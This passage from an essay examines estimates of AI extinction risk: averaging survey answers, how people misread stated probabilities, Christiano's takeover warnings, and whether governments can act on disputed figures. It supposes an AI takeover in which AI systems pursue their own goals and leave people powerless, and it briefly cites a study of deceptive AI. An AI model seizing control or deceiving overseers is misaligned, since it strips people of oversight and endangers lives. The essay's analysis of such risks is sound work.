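People who are uncertain about a model's inputs also have to choose which kind of average to use. Bates asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, about six steps to a catastrophe caused by an AI system that nobody controls. The questions adapted Carlsmith's premises and assumed that somebody builds advanced AI. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%, but the headline figure in Bates's essay is 1.6%.

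To get the lower figure, Bates had a computer assemble 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, it picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers together. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of their odds, converted back to a probability.

A typical product is low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six steps at 60% multiply to about 5%. If one of them falls to 10% and another rises to 100%, the product drops to 1.3%. Bates is right about this, and that someone who looks only at the average answers will miss it.

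But most of the reduction from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from choosing the geometric mean, not from the spread alone. When a computer draws the six answers independently and multiplies them, the ordinary mean of many such products approaches the product of the six average answers, which is again 18.7%. Bates acknowledges that the ordinary mean of the simulations is much higher than the geometric mean.

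Critics objected to that choice, and Nadia's case shows why. Her 10.6% was the weighted average of the three chances of extinction she thought possible. A geometric average of their odds, with the same weights, would give 3.5%, and if she bet at 3.5% on many similar questions, she should expect to lose money. Geometric pooling may be a sensible way to combine several people's opinions, but when one person is unsure which of several risks she faces, only the ordinary weighted average follows the rules of probability.

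Bates borrowed the method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations, a subject where averages can mislead. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion other civilisations or none, the average number would be five billion, but we would have a 50% chance of being alone. The average is a number of civilisations, but the question is whether there are any. In the AI case, each simulated result is already a probability of catastrophe, so the ordinary average of the results is the overall probability of catastrophe.

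Bates could reply that the 5,000 results are forecasts to be pooled, which would make the geometric mean easier to defend. But no respondent held most of these forecasts. The computer might combine an optimist's view of alignment with a pessimist's view of whether people could contain a misbehaving system. Of the two experts in the earlier example, one answered 90% to both questions and the other answered 10% to both. If the questions are successive steps to a catastrophe, the experts' own totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Mixing their answers at random also produces totals of 9%, which lowers the average to 25%. If the respondents' answers were linked in the way Field's survey suggests, the simulation lost that link. Bates's respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and their average was 23.2%, somewhat above the 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Such a link would produce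 a gap in this direction, though the gap could have other causes.

The essay puts less weight on the 1.6% than on its claim that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and it recommends more research into whether we do. That research could be worthwhile whichever mean is right, because the best policy for a low risk may be a poor one for a high risk. But the simulation alone doesn't justify the claim. About half of the randomly assembled forecasts were below 3%, which implies a 50% probability that we live in a low-risk world only if we consider each of the 42 people's answers equally likely to be right.

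## What a reported probability tells listeners and governments

Officials who settle on a single probability still have to communicate it, and listeners may understand something quite different. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what a forecast of a 30% chance of rain means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day in about three cases out of ten. Two thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer, but only between a fifth and a third of people in the European cities did. The most common answer there was that it would rain for 30% of the time. A woman in Athens said, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." Others thought it would rain in 30% of the region, and several people believed that three in ten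 meteorologists expected rain.

A forecast of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone doesn't specify a reference class, meaning what the 10% is a percentage of, so listeners supply their own. They could think that AI will kill a tenth of humanity, or that a tenth of experts expect extinction. Listeners who make the first mistake would expect about 800 million people to die for certain, rather than a 10% chance that everyone dies.

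Misreading a forecast can also affect what people do, though perhaps not by much. In the five-city study, people who understood the forecast would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 51% for those who thought it referred to the region. University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) describes an experiment in which only 43% of students realised that a forecast didn't specify how long or over how large an area it would rain. The rest were more likely to plan to carry an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket.

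Part of the confusion may come from how researchers worded the answers. *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2018) suggests that people avoided the correct answer because "days like tomorrow" is hard to imagine. More people chose correctly when the answer referred to the share of forecasts in a set that predicted rain.

Gigerenzer and colleagues advise forecasters always to state the reference class. Hubinger can't follow this advice, because extinction by AI has no agreed reference class. But he could say that he is more confident of extinction than of drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of which are red. This comparison rules out both mistakes without implying that his probability comes from counting extinctions.

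### Words for probabilities

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds the board had in mind. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all approved the sentence.

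Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave each expression a range of probabilities. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. Some colleagues laughed at the chart, and others objected that it gave language a false precision. According to the CIA's introduction to the essay, Kent's efforts to quantify such judgements did not prevail. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

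Even a fixed vocabulary can mislead. On Kent's chart, a 10% probability of extinction falls under "almost certainly not". A minister may stop worrying after reading that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone within ten years, but may call a meeting after reading that the probability is 10%. "Unlikely" and "a small chance" can also describe the same probability, but "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) criticises negative expressions such as "unlikely".

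### "A high risk of an AI takeover"

Paul Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and controlling what happens on Earth, with people powerless to stop them. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but his definition also included a takeover that everyone survived.

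The outcome and the deadline are fairly clear, but "high" is not. People would call a 10% chance of rain low but a 10% chance that a car will overturn very high, so a listener could take "high risk" to mean anything from a few per cent to near certainty. Christiano narrowed the range by adding that the risk was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible. He hoped governments would slow development down, which would make the real figure lower.

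He also said in the lecture that there was "meaningful risk" in the next six to 12 months. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead. So he seems to use "meaningful" for something near 10%, though another speaker might use it for 1%. The headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) is more precise than he was, since 6% and 15% are also more like 10% than 1%.

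The two statements can be consistent. A 10% risk every year comes to only 27% over three years, but he based the coin flip on the fastest possible development and said that much of the risk lay beyond the first year. A risk of 15% in the first year and 23% in each of the next two, for example, would make about 50%.

Another of his remarks, that for most people in the room "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident," is easy to exaggerate. Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, puts it in the headline, but in Wells's subheading it becomes the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". The remark only ranks causes of death, so it can be true even if the probability of dying from AI is below the 50% that "probably" requires. Suppose cancer would cause a quarter of the deaths that AI doesn't, and no other cause would be more common. AI would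 then be the most likely reason once its probability passed 20%.

### What a report must state

A listener needs to know five things to use somebody's probability. The table shows which of them Hubinger and Christiano supplied in the sentences quoted here.

| What the listener needs | Hubinger's "over 10%" | Christiano's "coin flip" |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | AI kills all humans | AI systems with their own goals take control |
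| Deadline | ten years | three years |
| Policies assumed | not stated | development continues as fast as possible |
| Deference to other people's views | not stated | not stated |
| How far new evidence would move it | not stated | not stated |

The assumed policies show whether people disagree about AI or, like Hana and Felix, only about how governments will respond.

Deference can skew an average of several people's probabilities. Suppose one adviser gives 1%. A second would give 20% on her own reading of the evidence, but she defers partly to the first and reports 10.5%, halfway between. The average of their own views is 10.5%, but the average of their reports is 5.75%, because it counts the first adviser's opinion twice. It's fine for the second adviser to defer, but she should report both the 20% and the 10.5%.

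The last item separates people like Viktor, whose estimate didn't change in response to a study of deceptive AI, from people like Nadia, whose estimate nearly doubled. It can also expose mistakes. For example, someone who puts extinction at one in a million can't consistently give a 1% chance to a cyberattack that would raise his estimate to one in a thousand.

Maya could cover all five in a few sentences. She is 10% confident that AI will kill everyone before September 2036. That is a weighted average of 12% if governments respond weakly and 4% if they respond strongly, since she thinks a weak response is three times as likely. From her own reading of the evidence she would say 20%, but she has lowered her estimate because forecasters she respects are less worried. She will raise it to 30% if an AI system seizes a power grid by 2030, and otherwise lower it to 5%.

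### Should people quote these numbers at all?

Harford asks what such forecasts are for. People make predictions to start conversations, attract attention and build reputations, as well as to help someone make a decision. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by heavily advertising his more successful forecasts. Harford complains that AI companies now have our attention and are distracting us from dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

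He also describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate without helping the company. Similarly, a government can't learn from a p(doom) of 10% whether to worry more about stolen models, engineered viruses or a gradual loss of control. This is a good reason to ask for more than one number, but it doesn't show that a single number is worthless.

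Gold objects that giving a number implies expertise and evidence. When the head of alignment science at Anthropic says 10%, most people without a technical background assume it's an expert estimate like an epidemiologist's, but it comes mostly from personal judgement. Gold accepts that such probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but thinks experts should warn the public by explaining how things could go wrong.

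He is right that many listeners will give the number too much authority. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", but anyone who repeats the figure can leave those words out. However, warnings without numbers have the problem Kent discovered. Gold says AI poses "serious risks", which is no clearer than "a serious possibility".

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the related complaint that experts turn vague fears into "pseudo-precise numbers", which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They cite Lina Khan, who called herself a techno-optimist when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would keep that label for people whose p(doom) is about a thousandth of hers. But the example also supports quoting numbers, because they would not have learned how far her view was from theirs if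 she had said only that she was optimistic.

Defenders of p(doom) argue that listeners learn more from a number than from a verbal description. In a debate about AI, the physicist Max Tegmark gave a figure above 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball gave one below 0.1%. Their odds differ by a factor of at least about 9,000, and the words "very worried" and "sceptical" would not have shown how large that gap was.

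Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing danger. In January 2022 President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility", a phrase Kent had told analysts to avoid. The combined forecast on Metaculus was 34% in mid-December, 45% when Biden spoke and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Those forecasters could follow troop movements and diplomacy. Evidence about AI extinction is much harder to interpret, so similar changes in a p(doom) would be less informative.

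### Can a government act on a probability it can't justify?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that a liberal democracy can't justify restricting its citizens by appealing to a disputed belief that a sensible person could refuse to share. People can ignore the odds someone offers on the Kentucky Derby, so that person doesn't owe anyone an explanation. But a government that restricts open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, burdens companies and people who may not share its fears, so it owes them reasons.

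If a government justifies a policy with a probability, it has to explain where the number came from, and only the forecaster can supply that explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor think no forecaster can supply one for extinction by AI, because there are no comparable cases, no reliable theory to calculate from and no track record that tests the relevant skill. They don't object to companies or academics using such forecasts. They put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom.

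A government can sometimes meet this demand by giving evidence instead of a probability. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work. Investigators can check that claim, and someone who thinks an AI takeover is absurd may still want to prevent such thefts.

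Declining to act also depends on a view of how likely the danger is. Suppose a restriction would halve the risk of extinction but do 0.1% as much harm as extinction would. Its expected benefit exceeds its harm if the probability of extinction is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the restriction as too harmful is acting as if the probability were lower than that, even if it refuses to name a figure.

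Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live can make the loss from extinction so large that almost any probability above zero justifies almost any restriction. This is a serious problem, but it comes from the value placed on the loss and would remain even if nobody stated a probability.

They could also reply that a government is more responsible for the burdens it imposes than for the dangers it allows. But if a company builds a system that might kill people who never agreed to the risk, those people can reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe. Governments often side with the people exposed to a danger, as when they require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. So the principle that the state must justify itself to those who bear the burdens doesn't clearly favour the developers.

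Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor could support their prediction with arguments about how restrictions work, but people who want restrictions can make such arguments too.

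### Policies that need no precise figure

Officials often need to know only whether a probability is above or below some threshold. The table compares each policy with doing nothing, using invented losses on a scale where extinction is a loss of 100. The threshold is the loss the policy causes, divided by the product of 100 and the share of the risk that the policy removes.

| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worthwhile if the probability of extinction is above |
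|---|---|---|---|
| Better security at AI companies | less than 0, because it prevents ordinary thefts | 5% | any probability, even 0% |
| Preparing to halt AI development quickly | 0.05 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Halting it for a year | 1 | 25% | 4% |
| Banning it indefinitely | 20 | 80% | 25% |

The four advisers who gave 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% would all support better security. Three would support preparing for a halt, two would support a one-year halt, and only one would support a ban. A government whose estimate is a range from 1% to 50% could improve security or prepare for a halt without narrowing that range.

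Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Only better security passes that test here. But a government that had never heard of extinction risk would have the same reason to adopt it, so a government using this test gives the risk no weight. The commenter suggests that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Better security passes that test too, but the most worried adviser would still put the risk at 47.5% after it was adopted.

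Defenders of forecasting say that officials benefit more from knowing which events would come before a catastrophe than from knowing its exact probability. The adviser who puts the probability of extinction at 1% would support a one-year halt after evidence that multiplied the odds by a little over four, and the adviser who puts it at 0.1% would need evidence about ten times as strong. Officials could ask both advisers now what evidence would be strong enough, and prepare in case it appears.
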